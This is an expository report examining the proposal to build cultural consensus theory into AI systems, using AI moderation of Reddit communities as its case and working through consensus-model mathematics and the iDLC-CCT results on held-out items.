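# Encoding shared cultural beliefs in AI systems: generalisation across communities and the attribution of decisions

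## The proposal and the argument behind it

An AI system that serves many groups will face questions on which those groups disagree, such as what counts as an insult, which foods are healthy or who looks trustworthy. Some researchers propose giving the system an explicit model of what each group agrees on, estimated from its members' answers. They expect this to help the system handle new cases and to make its decisions easier to understand, because people could trace them to beliefs the group holds. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2023) gives the clearest statement of the idea. It builds on cultural consensus theory (CCT), a family of statistical models from anthropology that use agreement between members to infer a group's shared answers and how well each member knows them.

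Moderation on the discussion site Reddit is a concrete case. Reddit hosts a very large number of separate forums, each with its own rules and volunteer moderators. On r/RoastMe, people post photographs of themselves and invite strangers to mock them. On r/santamonica, a forum about the Californian city, the rules ask members to respect one another. Suppose one AI moderator serves both. A joke about somebody's nose is what people go to r/RoastMe for, but it breaks the rules on r/santamonica. If the moderator applies a single standard of offensiveness, a strict one will remove nearly all the comments on r/RoastMe, a lax one will leave insults up on r/santamonica, and one in between will lead to some of both mistakes.

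Reddit is already trying something like this with its Rules Hub, which uses a language model to judge whether a post goes against the intent of a forum's rules. More than 700 communities had tested it by August, according to Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026). Human moderators choose which rules the tool enforces and what happens to a post that breaks one, according to Reddit's description, quoted by Social Media Today. Handling two forums is easier than handling the whole site, which has more than 100,000 communities and 130 million daily users, according to The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026).

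The natural fix is to give the moderator each forum's rules. Kachwala, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *PluRule*. They collected 13,371 cases from 1,989 Reddit communities in which a moderator had publicly told someone which rule a comment broke, and paired each with a comment from the same discussion that moderators had left alone. Given a comment and the forum's full list of rules, a model had to pick the rule the comment broke or answer "none". Answering "none" every time scores 50%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which newer models have since overtaken, scored 57.6% when it was also shown the whole discussion. It did much better on civility rules (69%) than on rules against low-effort comments (43%) or irrelevant ones (44%), which depend more on the forum's purpose.

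One of GPT-5.2's errors involved a comment on r/santamonica. A member insinuated that another user worked for a hotel's owner, then called the owner a rude name. The correct answer was the forum's rule against accusing people of being paid shills, but GPT-5.2 chose the general rule about respect. A reader could defend that choice, which is a weakness of the test, since the labels record only what volunteer moderators did. Still, the difficulty persists in later work with other models. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026), the model Jev-compact rose from 53.6% to 58.2% on PluRule cases when it received only the rules supported by the forum's past decisions on similar comments. The gain came from clearing innocent comments, while the share of rule-breaking comments that it matched to the right rule fell from 43.9% to 28.7%.

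Part of the problem is that moderators rely on more than the written rules. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025), which tries to recover the unwritten criteria from past moderation decisions, reports that Reddit communities differ in how far they tolerate similar content. The proposal is attractive because an AI moderator that encoded what each forum's members agree on would have some of the criteria that the written rules leave out.

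### How training on ratings loses disagreement

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict which word or fragment of a word comes next. It produces whole answers by repeating this prediction. After this stage, the model imitates the text it was trained on, including any insults, so developers train it further on people's judgments. In one common method, raters pick the better of two answers to the same request. A second network, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the ones raters picked tend to score higher. The developers then adjust the language model to produce answers that score highly.

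The usual formula for the reward model sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

where r is the score. Each answer has one score, and the formula has no place for who the rater is. Take some invented numbers. Asked whether to keep a rude joke, 90% of one forum's members say yes and 10% of another's do. If three-quarters of the raters come from the tolerant forum, then 70% of all ratings favour keeping it (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). The reward model gives "keep" a lead of about 0.85, and training pushes the moderator towards keeping the joke in both places. With equal numbers of raters from each forum, the lead is zero. The moderator then learns that the joke is a toss-up, which is a view that hardly anyone in either forum holds.

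Developers can avoid this by naming the forum in the request and collecting ratings from its members, and the scores may then differ by forum. But few of Reddit's communities are likely to have supplied any ratings. Kachwala and colleagues remark that models trained on data pooled from many communities often fail to account for a comment being acceptable in one community and against the rules in another.

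The choice of raters therefore matters a good deal. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that the "human preferences" that guide a model's training are in practice the judgments of the annotators who label the data, and that project managers or paying clients often decide which values those annotators should prioritise.

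The aim of this work is usually called "alignment", which means getting an AI system to act in accordance with what people want or value. The term doesn't specify which people. In a narrower, statistical sense, a model is aligned with a group if it predicts the group's answers well. A system can do this without acting on the group's values. For example, it might predict perfectly what the members of r/santamonica find disrespectful and still remove comments for some other reason.

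In this report, a shared cultural belief is an answer to a question that most members of a group would give and have learned from one another. It is harder to establish that they learned the answer from one another than that they agree on it. Rajadesingan, Resnick and Budak, in *Quick, Community-Specific Learning*, studied political forums on Reddit that keep distinct and stable levels of toxic comments, and they list four processes that could keep a forum's norms stable. People may choose forums that suit them, learn the norms before they first post, learn them afterwards, or leave if they do not fit. Only learning makes the agreement cultural in this sense, but a survey of the members would look much the same whichever process was responsible.

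A community is the set of people to whom someone ascribes a shared belief. It may be a country, an online forum or a cluster that a statistical model finds in data, and the choice affects which beliefs appear to be shared. In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023), raters from several world regions judged how offensive the same kind of material was, and their ratings differed even though they all had a definition to work from. The average score was 1.19 in the Arab region and 0.80 in the Sinosphere (China and its cultural neighbours). Yet participants from China alone averaged under 0.6, so the regional average describes them poorly. Ratings also varied widely within each region. In the four regions with the highest and lowest averages, the standard deviations ranged from 1.19 to 1.48, at least three times the largest gap between those averages. Some of that spread must come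 from the items, which were not all equally offensive.

### What Gürkan and Suchow propose

Most of the 2023 paper concerns a statistical model, iDLC-CCT, which extends CCT to predict a group's answer to a question the group has not yet been asked. The introduction motivates the model partly with a version of the moderation problem, in which software may predict whether a post fits a community's norms without accounting for subsets of members who hold different norms. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (Gürkan, 2024), a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, gives the example of a slang term that one group finds offensive and another finds funny.

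The proposal about AI systems takes up one paragraph of the paper's discussion section. Gürkan and Suchow call the integration of CCT into AI systems a "promising application" and give interoperability as its purpose. They do not define the term, which normally refers to the ability of separate systems to work together, and the rest of the paragraph is about other benefits. They write that CCT would give AI systems "a more culturally nuanced understanding of consensus beliefs", which could make the systems generalise significantly better. It could also make them more transparent, since "decisions could be attributed to culturally shared beliefs or norms", and users might come to trust them more. They add that developers can build "ethically sound and culturally sensitive" systems by aligning the systems' decision-making more closely with shared beliefs.

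These are forecasts, and the paper's experiments did not test them. The experiments used existing ratings of jokes, faces, risks, public figures and foods. Gürkan and Suchow kept about a fifth of the items out of training and checked how well their model predicted people's ratings of them. That bears on whether a model can learn a group's judgments. But no AI system in the experiments made decisions for a community, so there were none to attribute to a belief, and nobody asked users about trust. Gürkan and Suchow are fairly open about this gap. They end the paragraph with the caveat that integration will need "carefully designed methods" for translating a consensus into a working system, which the paper does not supply. They also leave open how well their model would stand up to people who coordinate their answers to shift the consensus. They raise this problem about tools for building consensus,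 but members of a forum would have the same temptation if they knew that their answers set the moderator's standard.

Gürkan's summary repeats the claims about generalisation and attribution almost word for word. It leaves out the claim about trust and the caveat, so people who read only the summary see the idea stated somewhat more confidently.

The technical idea slightly predates the proposal. Gürkan and Suchow (2022), in *Cultural alignment of machine-vision representations*, applied an earlier version of the model to first impressions of faces. The data held over a million judgments of 1,000 computer-generated faces on 34 traits, such as how trustworthy or smart a person looks, with 30 people rating each face on each trait. On every trait, a model that allowed for several groups with different shared impressions predicted the ratings better than a model that assumed one consensus for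 everybody. The improvement was large for whether a face "looks like you", which cannot have one correct answer for everyone. "Alignment" in that paper means a good statistical fit between the model's predictions and people's ratings. The discussion suggests extending the method to other images and to text, but the claims about transparency and trust first appear in the 2023 paper.

### The argument in five premises

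Gürkan and Suchow do not lay their reasoning out step by step. For the benefits they expect to follow, something like these five premises has to hold:

1. Communities have shared beliefs, and researchers can measure them.
2. A model can learn those beliefs.
3. What the model learns generalises, including from one community to another.
4. People can then attribute the system's decisions to those beliefs.
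5. Agreement within a community is a good reason for the system to act as it does.

The first three premises are empirical. For the AI moderator, premise 1 requires that members of r/santamonica, if asked separately, would largely agree about which comments are disrespectful. They might not; the rule could reflect the taste of a few moderators. Another early study by Gürkan and Suchow, *Learning and enforcing a cultural consensus in online communities* (2022), shows how much can depend on the choice of community. They collected ratings from two Reddit forums where people score the attractiveness of faces from 0 to 10. One, r/truerateme, has a defined scale and strict moderators, while the other, r/rateme, leaves more room for personal impressions. They fitted their model only to r/truerateme, reasoning that its strict enforcement gave good reason to believe a consensus existed. This choice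 is sensible for studying how newcomers learn a norm, but it provides little evidence about forums where nobody enforces agreement, which an AI moderator would also have to serve.

Premise 2 concerns whether a model can learn such beliefs from survey answers, past decisions or training text, and reproduce them without distortion. Premise 3 is easy to read too generously because "generalise" could mean several things. An AI moderator might correctly judge new comments in a forum it has data from. It might stay accurate as that forum's membership changes. Or it might correctly judge comments in a forum it has no data from, which is what the operators of a site with 100,000 communities would most want. Successfully predicting how the same pool of people will rate new jokes or faces is evidence of the first kind of generalisation. The proposal refers only to the models' "generalizability", without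 specifying which kind.

Premise 4 is partly empirical and partly a matter of what "attribute" should mean. Suppose the moderator removes a joke that the members of r/santamonica would also have removed. The decision matches their shared belief, but the moderator may have reacted to a single swear word and would also have removed a friendly comment containing it. Attribution is easy to establish if it means only that a decision matches what the community thinks. Showing that the belief produced the decision requires evidence that the decision would have changed had the belief been different.

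Premise 5 is normative, so no survey could establish it. The members of r/RoastMe enjoy insults, and this seems a decent reason to leave the insults up, since the people in the photographs asked for them. But a forum whose members agree that it is funny to harass a stranger who never joined has just as much consensus. Anyone who would treat the two forums differently is relying on something besides agreement.

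The expected benefits depend on different premises, so some could be achieved without the others. Better generalisation depends on premises 1 to 3. Transparency does not depend on premise 3, because people could still trace the decisions of a moderator that works for only one forum. The description "ethically sound" depends on premise 5. It is harder to say which premises trust depends on. A survey could test whether users would trust such a system more, but they might trust it because it is presented as representing their community, whether or not it does.

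## Measuring shared beliefs from agreement

Suppose an anthropologist asks twenty villagers which wild plants are safe to eat. The villagers sometimes disagree, some are guessing, and the anthropologist has no answer key. Cultural consensus theory deals with cases like this. If it works, a developer could use it to find out what members of r/santamonica regard as disrespectful, as the proposal's first premise requires.

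The theory came out of a dispute about whether anthropologists can trust what people tell them. Weller (2024), in *A. Kimball Romney*, a memoir of the anthropologist who led the work, recalls that H. Russell Bernard and his coauthors had found that half of what people remembered about their interactions with others was wrong. Romney replied that the errors followed patterns, and showed that he could predict people's accuracy from the reliability of their answers. The idea behind this goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman, who observed in 1910 that the agreement between two people's answers depends on how far each agrees with the true answers. William Batchelder, a mathematical psychologist, heard Romney's results and connected them with the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 work on how the accuracy of a jury's verdict depends on the competence of its jurors. Romney, Weller and Batchelder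 (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, then set out the first full version of the theory for anthropologists.

### Recovering the answers

The model covers questions with a fixed number of options, L, of which the group considers one correct. Person i knows the answer to any given question with probability Dᵢ, called the person's cultural competence, and otherwise picks one of the L options at random. Someone with a competence of .7 who faces five options will answer correctly 76% of the time, because they know 70% of the answers and guess a fifth of the rest correctly. Later papers call this model the General Condorcet Model.

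With an answer key, it would be easy to work back from a person's score to their competence. Romney and colleagues do it without one by looking at pairs. Two people both know the answer with probability DᵢDⱼ, and then they must match. In every other case at least one of them is guessing, and a random guess matches whatever the other person says with probability 1/L. So the probability that they match is

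DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ)/L.

The answer key does not appear in this formula. The researcher can observe how often two people match, and solve for the product of their competences:

DᵢDⱼ = (L × match rate − 1) / (L − 1).

The match rate for one pair gives only the product of their competences, but three people give three products, which are enough to work out each person's competence. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla answer a long list of true/false questions. Ana and Ben match on 86% of them, Ana and Carla on 72.5%, and Ben and Carla on 70%. The formula converts these rates to products of .72, .45 and .40. Multiplying the two products that involve Ana and dividing by the third gives .72 × .45 / .40 = .81, the square of Ana's competence, so her competence is .9. Ben's is then .72/.9 = .8, and Carla's is .45/.9 = .5.

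Larger groups give many more equations than unknowns. For example, 41 people form 820 pairs, which give 820 equations for 41 competences. The equations won't agree exactly, because match rates on a finite list of questions vary by chance, so a computer finds the competences that come closest to satisfying all of them.

The next step is to infer the answers, giving more weight to people who know more. Ana answers a true/false question correctly with probability .95 (she knows 90% of the answers and guesses half of the rest correctly), so she is 19 times as likely to be right as wrong. By Bayes' rule, her saying "true" multiplies the odds in favour of "true" by 19. The factor is 9 for Ben and 3 for Carla. In general, it is (1 + D)/(1 − D) for someone who knows a proportion D of the answers.

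Suppose that "true" and "false" start out equally likely, and that Ana says "true" while Ben and Carla say "false". The odds of "true" are then 19 to 27 (9 × 3), a probability of about .41, so the majority's answer is more likely to be correct. If Carla's competence were only .2, her answer would contribute a factor of 1.5 instead of 3. The odds would be 19 to 13.5, a probability of about .58, and Ana's answer would be more likely to be correct even though the other two disagree with her.

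### Tests with known answers

Romney and colleagues first tried the method on questions whose answers they already knew. They gave 40 true/false items of general knowledge to 41 students in the student union at the University of California, Irvine. They then estimated each student's competence twice, once from the matches between students' answers alone and once from the answer key. The two sets of estimates correlated at .93 and had similar averages (.54 from matches, .49 from the key). The method inferred the right answer for 39 of the 40 items. The exception was a statement that the star of the film *Spartacus* was called Burton, which most of the students marked "true" although the star was Kirk Douglas.

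They also picked four of the students, two strong and two weak, and ran the model on those four alone. It classified 37 of the 40 items correctly, which they found remarkable for so few people. A simple majority vote would have been enough for most of these, since at least three of the four students agreed on 30 of the items and were right every time. The weights only mattered on the ten items where the students split two against two. The model got seven of those right, and guessing would get five on average.

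Two university exams gave similar results. In a history of psychology final with 60 students and five options per question, competence estimated from matches between students' answers correlated .978 with competence estimated from the answer key. The correlation was .89 in a midterm on the psychology of humour with 35 students and four options per question.

All of these tests used factual questions because their answers can be checked against a key. The support for cultural beliefs is more indirect. Romney and colleagues cite James Boster's study of the Aguaruna, an Amazonian people. Boster led informants through gardens and asked them to name each variety of manioc, a root crop. Those who agreed most with others also gave the most consistent answers when he asked again. Romney and colleagues also cite Garro's finding that older women and healers in a Mexican town agreed more about illness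 than younger women and non-healers did. Both findings fit the idea that people agree because they know the same things, but neither establishes that the inferred answers are what the community believes.

The method needs few people. Romney and colleagues calculated how many informants a researcher would need for true/false questions. If average competence is .5 and the researcher wants to settle at least 95% of the questions with a confidence of .999, the researcher needs 29 informants. If average competence is .7 and a confidence of .99 is enough, nine will do. Textbooks on psychological testing at the time recommended samples of 300 to 1,000. Romney and colleagues could use fewer because they were looking for one answer per question in domains where people largely agree, but they describe their numbers as minimums and a rough guide.

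The calculation also covers only chance error. Twenty-nine people who post on r/santamonica every day might give a precise estimate of what daily posters think but a poor estimate of what everyone else on the forum thinks.

### Checking for a single answer key

Everything so far assumes that the group has one set of answers. To check this, Romney and colleagues put the match rates, corrected for guessing, into a table with a row and a column for each person. If there is a single answer key, each entry should be roughly the product of two people's competences, so one list of competences should be able to reproduce the whole table. Factor analysis breaks the table down into such lists, called factors, and a factor's eigenvalue measures how much of the table it accounts for. Each person's value on the first factor, called a loading, is the estimate of their competence. With a single key, these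 loadings should all be positive, the first eigenvalue should be several times the second, and the rest should be small.

Romney and colleagues also used this test on data that Weller had collected in a Guatemalan town. She had asked people to classify 27 diseases as contagious or not, and as needing hot or cold remedies. Many writers had assumed that people across Latin America shared a belief in the hot-cold distinction.

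| Questions | People | First eigenvalue relative to second | Negative loadings | Average correlation between two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 41 | 5.1 | none | .30 |
| Contagious or not | 24 | about 9 | none | .69 |
| Hot or cold remedy | 23 | about 1.2 | 11 | .13 |

The informants clearly shared a view on contagion. All 24 gave the same answer for nine of the diseases, average competence was .82, and the model gave an answer for every disease with a confidence above .9999. The hot-cold answers failed the test. Romney and colleagues then analysed the 12 people with positive loadings separately, in case they formed their own group, and still found no single answer key. They concluded that these informants had no coherent shared belief about which diseases need which remedy.

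The general-knowledge data comfortably passed the test, even though Romney and colleagues say such trivia is probably not a cultural pattern. Of the three data sets, they think only the contagion answers clearly reflect a cultural belief. Like a survey of forum members, the test can't show that people learned their answers from one another.

The 1986 paper gives no number for "several times". Researchers later settled on a ratio of 3 to 1, and many still use it. *N of questions*, a set of teaching slides from Lehigh University, requires a ratio of at least 4, an average loading of at least .50 and few negative loadings. Work with newer Bayesian versions of the theory suggests a ratio closer to 5. None of these cut-offs follows from the model, and a ratio of 3 does not guarantee that there is only one key.

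The ratio can be high even when people completely disagree. Mueller and Veinott (2008), in *Cultural Mixture Modeling*, applied the test to 19 United States Senate votes that a trade union federation had singled out as important to its members. The first factor accounted for 92% of the variance and was 25 times the size of the second. The two parties voted in nearly opposite ways, so a single dimension with one party at each end could reproduce almost the whole table. More than half of the loadings were negative, meaning that those senators went against the supposed consensus more often than if they had guessed. Requiring positive loadings rules out consensus in this case, so that rule matters at least as much as the ratio.

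Mueller and Veinott's larger complaint is that when a group fails the test, the result doesn't show whether everybody has their own opinion or whether there are two camps. They reanalysed the hot-cold data with a model that sorts people into groups with different answers, and two groups fitted best. The groups agreed about 13 of the diseases. Among the other 14, one group tended to prescribe hot remedies for contagious diseases (a correlation of .79), and the other tended to prescribe cold ones (−.85).

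Those two correlations are nearly a single finding, because on diseases selected for disagreement between the groups, a pattern in one group more or less guarantees the reverse pattern in the other. But people were sorted into groups using only their answers about remedies, so the link with contagion is some evidence that the division was real. I would not claim more than that from 23 people, but it does make it seem hasty to conclude "no shared belief" from the failed test.

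*Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)* (Lacy and Snodgrass, 2016) proposes a more direct check, which measures how much better the inferred answers and competences predict people's actual responses than guessing does. For example, if guessing got 400 out of 1,000 responses wrong and the model got 100 wrong, the model would have removed 75% of the error. This measure is easier to interpret than a ratio of eigenvalues. It is also closer to what an AI moderator's developers would want to know, since a moderator has to get particular judgments right. *A Formal Method for Detecting and Describing Cultural Complexity* (Lacy, Snodgrass and colleagues, 2018) extends the classical method to look for two or more answer keys without defining the groups beforehand.

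Researchers still use the 3 to 1 rule despite these criticisms, though some now supplement it. *Food Salience and the Nutrition Transition in Kiribati*, a study of food preferences in the Pacific, uses the rule but also reports how far the observed agreement between people differs from the model's predictions, and how many competence estimates fall outside the possible range of 0 to 1.

### Response bias and answers on a scale

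The 1986 model assumes that people who don't know an answer choose evenly among the options, but real people tend to favour some options over others. Suppose that nobody in a group knows anything about a subject, but that everyone says "true" four times out of five. Any two of them will match 68% of the time (.8² + .2²). Under the model's assumption, pure guessers would match only 50% of the time, so the formula gives everybody an estimated competence of .6. The eigenvalue test will not reveal the problem, because one factor dominates and all the loadings are positive. The model will then assign a high probability to "true" as the correct answer to nearly every question.

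Something similar could happen if forum members tick "disrespectful" whenever they are unsure. Romney and colleagues knew of this problem and suggested a second measure of agreement, based on covariance, which this habit does not affect. A researcher can calculate both and compare them.

Response bias becomes harder to ignore when people answer on a scale. Asked how offensive a joke is from 0 to 1, some people use the whole scale and others never leave the middle. Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder (2014), in *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses*, model this in two steps. First the person forms a private judgment, which Anders and colleagues call a latent appraisal:

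Yᵢₖ = Tₖ + error.

Tₖ is the group's shared answer to question k. The error averages zero and has a standard deviation of Eᵢ × λₖ, where λₖ is the difficulty of the question and Eᵢ describes the person. Anders and colleagues call Eᵢ competency, which is confusing, because a larger Eᵢ means larger errors and so less competence. The person then turns the private judgment into a mark on the scale:

Xᵢₖ = aᵢYᵢₖ + bᵢ.

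The shift bias bᵢ moves all of a person's marks up or down, and the scale bias aᵢ spreads them out or squeezes them together. The model applies both biases on a stretched version of the scale, log(x/(1 − x)), so neither can push a mark below 0 or above 1.

Anders and colleagues illustrate this with someone judging how dangerous three kinds of Pacific fish are to eat after the Fukushima nuclear accident. The shared answers are .1, .3 and .8. This person has a shift bias of 1.5 and a scale bias of .75, so they tend to see all fish as dangerous and not very different from one another. Without random error, the equations give marks of about .46, .70 and .93. The person ranks the fish in the same order as the group, and the model can detect this agreement, whereas a simple average of everyone's marks would be pulled upwards.

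However, the model can estimate a person's bias only relative to other people's. To make the estimates possible, Anders and colleagues fix the average bias in a group at neutral. If every member of a forum marks high, the model cannot distinguish a shared habit from a shared belief, and counts the high marks as the consensus.

The continuous model also allows for several groups, each with its own answers, and assigns each person to one of them. The researcher chooses the number of groups, then generates artificial data from the fitted model and checks whether the eigenvalues resemble those of the real data, which takes some judgment. In one trial with simulated data from three groups of 20 people answering 30 questions, the model placed everyone in the right group. When Anders and colleagues allowed a fourth group, the model left it empty. These results are good, but the simulated people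 behaved exactly as the model assumes.

Real groups may be harder to find. Anders and colleagues warn in a footnote that an extra group may not produce a visible second factor if it is small, or if its answers correlate highly with the main group's. Many minorities within a forum fit that description. For example, 5% of members might agree with everyone else about most comments and differ only on jokes about their religion, and the eigenvalue test could easily miss them.

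Other researchers have kept extending CCT. *The Interval Consensus Model* handles answers given as ranges, and Gürkan and Suchow built iDLC-CCT on the continuous model. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) uses CCT to study language models.

### Independent answers on one topic

CCT also requires people to answer independently. If Ben fills in the survey and a friend copies him, their answers match perfectly, which raises the model's estimates of both their competences. Even if both estimates stayed at .8, Ben's opinion would count twice. In the earlier example, it would multiply the odds by 81 instead of 9, which is enough to outvote Ana without Carla.

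Reddit votes and reports are plentiful, but they break this assumption because people can often see how others have voted on a comment before they react to it. A private survey would avoid that influence, but people may still share a mistake without consulting one another, as the students did about *Spartacus*.

The questions should also belong to one topic and be about equally difficult. Somebody who knows a lot about sailing may know nothing about tennis, so a single competence score for both would be misleading. Similarly, a forum member may have a good sense of what others find rude but little idea of what they consider off-topic. In simulations, Romney and colleagues found that even fairly large differences in difficulty did little harm. They were more worried about individual questions that differ greatly from the rest, and they advise against relying heavily on the inferred answer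 to any one question. This is a problem for an AI moderator, which has to decide about one comment at a time.

A researcher also cannot run CCT on a single question, as *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) points out, because CCT estimates respondents' competences from their agreement across many questions. To learn whether r/santamonica's members find one comment disrespectful, a developer would have to ask them about many comments.

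The wording of the questions also matters, because Romney and colleagues intend the model for shared beliefs and say that personal preferences need a different kind of model. Some members could know the answer to "Does this comment break the forum's standards of respect?" better than others. But "Does this comment bother you?" is about the person answering, so there may be no common answer to recover.

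### Competence is agreement, not accuracy

Competence scores are calculated only by comparing people's answers with one another. Researchers sometimes treat high scorers as people who know the truth, as the word "competence" suggests. *An empirical comparison of knowledge and skill*, a study of traditional ecological knowledge, uses competence scores from true/false questionnaires to measure what people know. This can be reasonable where a community has learned from long experience.

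In the Guatemalan data, 17 of the 24 informants said that polio is not contagious. Polio is contagious, but with a majority that large and an average competence of .82, the model's answer is almost certainly "not contagious". The seven informants who answered correctly get lower competence scores because they disagreed with the majority. The result accurately describes what people in the town believe, but it would be dangerous to rely on it for medical information about polio.

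A researcher's own answer key can have the same defect. The general-knowledge test marks as false the statement that Vesuvius destroyed a city called Herculaneum in 79 AD, presumably because the expected answer was Pompeii, but the eruption destroyed both. The model disagreed with the key only about *Spartacus*, so it must also have inferred "false" for Herculaneum, and this counted as a success.

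There may be no fact about a forum's standards of respect beyond what its members agree on, so agreement could be exactly what a developer wants to measure. However, a member who is often the target of the forum's jokes may disagree with the others about those jokes. The model then estimates that member's competence as low and gives their answers less weight.

Some researchers go further and remove such people. *Comprehending Adverbs of Doubt and Certainty in Health Communication*, a study of how people understand these words, found a ratio of 7.73 between the first two eigenvalues and a median competence of .62. It then dropped eight participants with scores below .30 before calculating the group's answers. That may be harmless if the eight were not paying attention, but if they understood the words differently, the group's answers describe only the people who already agreed. *Culture as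 Consensus* (1999), a critique with the same title as the 1986 paper, questions whether anyone can find one true account of a culture among conflicting reports.

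## Predicting a group's answer to a new question

An AI moderator will mostly have to judge comments that nobody has rated, and classic CCT cannot predict what a group would think of them. Gürkan and Suchow compare the theory's representation of a culture to a lookup table of questions and the group's answers. If members of r/santamonica have rated 500 comments, the table has 500 entries. It has no answer for a new comment, even one that differs from a rated comment by a single word. To cover twice as many of a group's beliefs, a researcher has to ask twice as many questions.

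Their model, iDLC-CCT (infinite deep latent construct CCT), replaces the table with a function that takes a numerical description of an item and returns the group's predicted answer, even if no one has rated the item.

### From a table to a function

The numerical description is an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network uses to represent a word, sentence or image. A network that learns from text gives similar lists to words that appear in similar contexts. In *Computational Methods for Predicting and Understanding Food Judgment*, Gandhi, Zou and colleagues (2021) examined the embeddings of 172 foods and found that the main difference among them separated pepperoni pizza and onion rings from apples and lettuce. The network had learned from news articles, without any ratings of healthiness.

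Gürkan and Suchow use embeddings from networks that others have trained, and leave them unchanged. Their model learns a set of weights for each group, with one weight for each number in the embedding. Group v's answer to question k is then

Tᵥₖ = φₖ · ωᵥ,

where φₖ is the item's embedding and ωᵥ is the group's weights. The dot means that each number is multiplied by its weight and the results are added up.

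Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, the first high for comments that mock someone's looks and the second high for comments about local affairs. (Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and a single one rarely has such a clear meaning.) A joke about somebody's nose that nobody in either forum has seen might have the embedding (0.9, 0.2). If r/RoastMe's weights for "acceptable" are 2 and −1, its predicted answer is 0.9 × 2 + 0.2 × (−1) = 1.6. If r/santamonica's weights are −3 and 1, its predicted answer is −2.5. On a scale from 0 to 1, these predictions become .83 and .08.

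The rest of the model is the continuous version of CCT, including its response biases. Someone in r/santamonica with a scale bias of 0.8 and a shift bias of 0.5 would mark the joke at about .18 instead of .08, ignoring random error. Gürkan and Suchow also reverse the competence scale, so that a larger number means smaller errors.

The model often has more weights than training items. For one of the risk datasets, it learns 300 weights per group from 100 items. Many sets of weights would fit those items perfectly, but most of them would predict new items badly. The model therefore uses ridge regression, which keeps weights close to zero unless larger ones fit the ratings clearly better.

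The word "deep" in the model's name refers to the networks that produced the embeddings. The part that learns from people's answers is only a weighted sum, so the model can represent differences between two groups only if they involve features in the embeddings. Gandhi and colleagues dropped "squash" from their list of foods because it is also a sport, and their embeddings give each word a single list of numbers. An AI moderator would often have this problem with phrases such as "nice one", which can be praise or a sneer but has the same embedding in both cases if it is embedded without context.

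### Inferring the number of groups

iDLC-CCT infers the number of groups with a Dirichlet process, so the researcher doesn't have to choose it. The process can be pictured as breaking a stick. A random share of the stick goes to the first group, a random share of what remains goes to the second, and so on without end. The length of each group's share is the probability that a person belongs to that group, before their answers are taken into account. One setting controls how large the shares tend to be. At a value of 1, they average a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, while higher values spread people over more groups.

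The model then combines these starting probabilities with people's answers. If Ben's ratings fit the second group's weights much better than the first's, he will probably end up in the second group, and his ratings will help to determine its weights. The model allows an unlimited number of groups, but most stay empty, so the number of occupied groups depends on the data. In practice, Gürkan and Suchow limit the number of groups to save computing time. A group found this way may improve predictions without being a real community.

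All this takes a lot of computation. Gürkan and Suchow used a random 5,000 of the 59,132 people whose ratings were in one dataset. They also describe a faster method for larger datasets. It puts each person in the group whose answers correlate best with theirs, re-estimates every group's answers, and starts a new group when someone fits none of the existing ones well enough. It repeats these steps until everybody fits. The researcher decides how close the fit must be, which again gives them some influence over the number of groups.

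### Results on held-out items

Gürkan and Suchow tested the model on 40 sets of ratings, each time holding out about a fifth of the items. The risk ratings come from Sudeep Bhatia's *Predicting Risk Perception*, which had already used word embeddings to predict how people rate new risks.

Accuracy here is R², the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions account for. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always predicts the average rating scores 0.

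| What people rated | Items | Held out | R², one consensus | R², several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How funny jokes are | 140 | 28 | .27 | .27 |
| How effective public figures are as leaders | 293 | 58 | .31 | .35 |
| Risk of technologies | 125 | 25 | .33 | .36 |
| Risk of daily activities | 125 | 25 | .26 | .32 |
| Risks that participants named | 200 | 40 | .47 | .50 |
| Healthiness of foods (lay people) | 172 | 34 | .52 | .56 |
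| Healthiness of foods (dietitians) | 172 | 34 | .43 | .43 |
| First impressions of faces (average of 33 traits) | 1,000 | 200 | .32 | .41 |

Across all 40 datasets, R² averaged .33 with one consensus and .41 with several. Classic CCT scored zero on 38 of them and averaged .003. Adding embeddings therefore raised R² by .33, but Gürkan and Suchow report a gain of .22 in their text. They also write that the typical error fell by .12 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the figures in their table imply .15. The lower numbers in the text look like a slip, and they understate the model's improvement.

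Classic CCT is easy to beat on this test, however, because it has no information about a new item. It can only make the same guess for every new item, so its expected score is near zero. Ridge regression on the embeddings, without the rest of CCT, is a stronger baseline. On the leadership data it scored .13, compared with .31 for the model with one consensus and .35 for the model with several.

Some of that advantage comes from modelling individual raters. When Gürkan and Suchow gave everyone in the leadership data the same shift bias, R² fell from .35 to .25. The model does better partly because it predicts that someone who has given high ratings so far will keep doing so. This is less useful to an AI moderator, which needs to estimate what the group thinks.

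However, R² probably understates how well the model predicts a group's answer. *Predicting judgments of food healthiness with deep latent-construct cultural consensus theory*, a companion paper by Gürkan and Suchow (2023), explains that the target was each person's own rating. Individual ratings contain quirks that no consensus could predict. *Face evaluation*, a review of research on judging faces, stresses how much complex judgments depend on the rater and on how that rater responds to particular faces.

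Averages are easier to predict because many of the individual quirks cancel out. Gandhi and colleagues predicted the average healthiness rating of held-out foods with an R² between .69 and .76, using only ridge regression on embeddings. *Deep models of superficial face judgments* (Peterson, Uddenberg and colleagues, 2022), the source of the face data, reports between .5 and .8 for most traits with a similar method. These figures aren't comparable with .41, but they suggest that a group's typical answer is fairly predictable. They don't show how much iDLC-CCT would add for a developer who already knows who belongs to each community and wants only its average answer.

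### The gain from several groups

Allowing several groups raised the average R² by .08, but most of the gain came from the faces. The average for the other seven datasets rose only from .37 to .40. R² did not improve for jokes, even though the model sorted the raters into 12 groups.

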